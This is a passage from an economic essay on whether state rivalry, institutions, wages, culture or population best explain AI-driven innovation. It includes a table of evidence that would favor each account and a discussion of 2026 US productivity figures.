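The rival-states account predicts that no government acting alone can stop AI development for long, because developers can move and competitors abroad will continue. In the earlier example, five states each had an even chance of suppressing an idea, so the chance that all five did so was 1 in 32. If only two countries can build the most advanced AI, the chance at the same odds is 1 in 4, and it would be higher if they agreed to act together. Advanced AI also needs large data centers, which are much harder to move across a border than Galileo's manuscripts were.

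Rivalry between states may weaken the limits that institutions impose, since a government with slow procedures could fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology, their online publication, that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems. Rivalry may make those limits harder to rely on, because a country worried about losing a race could remove a useful safeguard as readily as a pointless delay.

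Rivalry between the United States and China also doesn't guarantee that either will innovate well. Frey thinks a few powerful companies are holding back the United States, while the Communist Party's control is holding back China. Rivalry can also end in war. Mokyr calls this a "knife-edge problem" because rivalry encouraged progress after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik but led to disaster in August 1914. By his count, Europe had only 60 to 70 years without a major conflict between 1500 and 2000.

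### Telling the accounts apart

AI allows a test that history never did, because people in many countries can use exactly the same model. If the model's effects differ between countries, differences in the minds AI supplies can't be the reason. The table lists the observations that would favor each account.

| Account | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Population | Growth rises along with the amount of AI research, even where rules, prices and attitudes stay the same |
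| Institutions | The same model raises output much more in places that approve new products quickly and let new firms compete |
| Wages and energy | Firms adopt AI first where a finished piece of work is expensive, and others follow as computing gets cheaper |
| Culture | Gains are largest where people can check results and welcome them, after allowing for wages and laws |
| Rival states | Work that one country bans continues in another, and slows when governments act together |

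Researchers would need to compare similar firms or industries, because rich countries tend to have high wages, good courts and skilled workers together. National totals are a much weaker test, but they can show whether anything dramatic has happened yet.

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had first estimated 3.6%. The rate was only 0.3% in the first quarter (Quartz 2026), so single quarters are a poor guide. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

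In March 2026, Imas already saw signs of AI in the national productivity figures (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). That is plausible, since productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But 2.3% is close to the 2.2% average since 1947, and the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released. Manufacturing productivity also fell by 0.1% over the latest year, which would be surprising if AI were already replacing labor throughout the economy.

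None of this refutes the population account. Steam added almost nothing to British productivity in its first decades, and AI's largest research results are only months old. A discovery about distances between points may also never raise output much. Stronger evidence would be a series of AI inventions in areas such as energy, medicine or manufacturing, with records of how long each took to reach customers and what delayed it.
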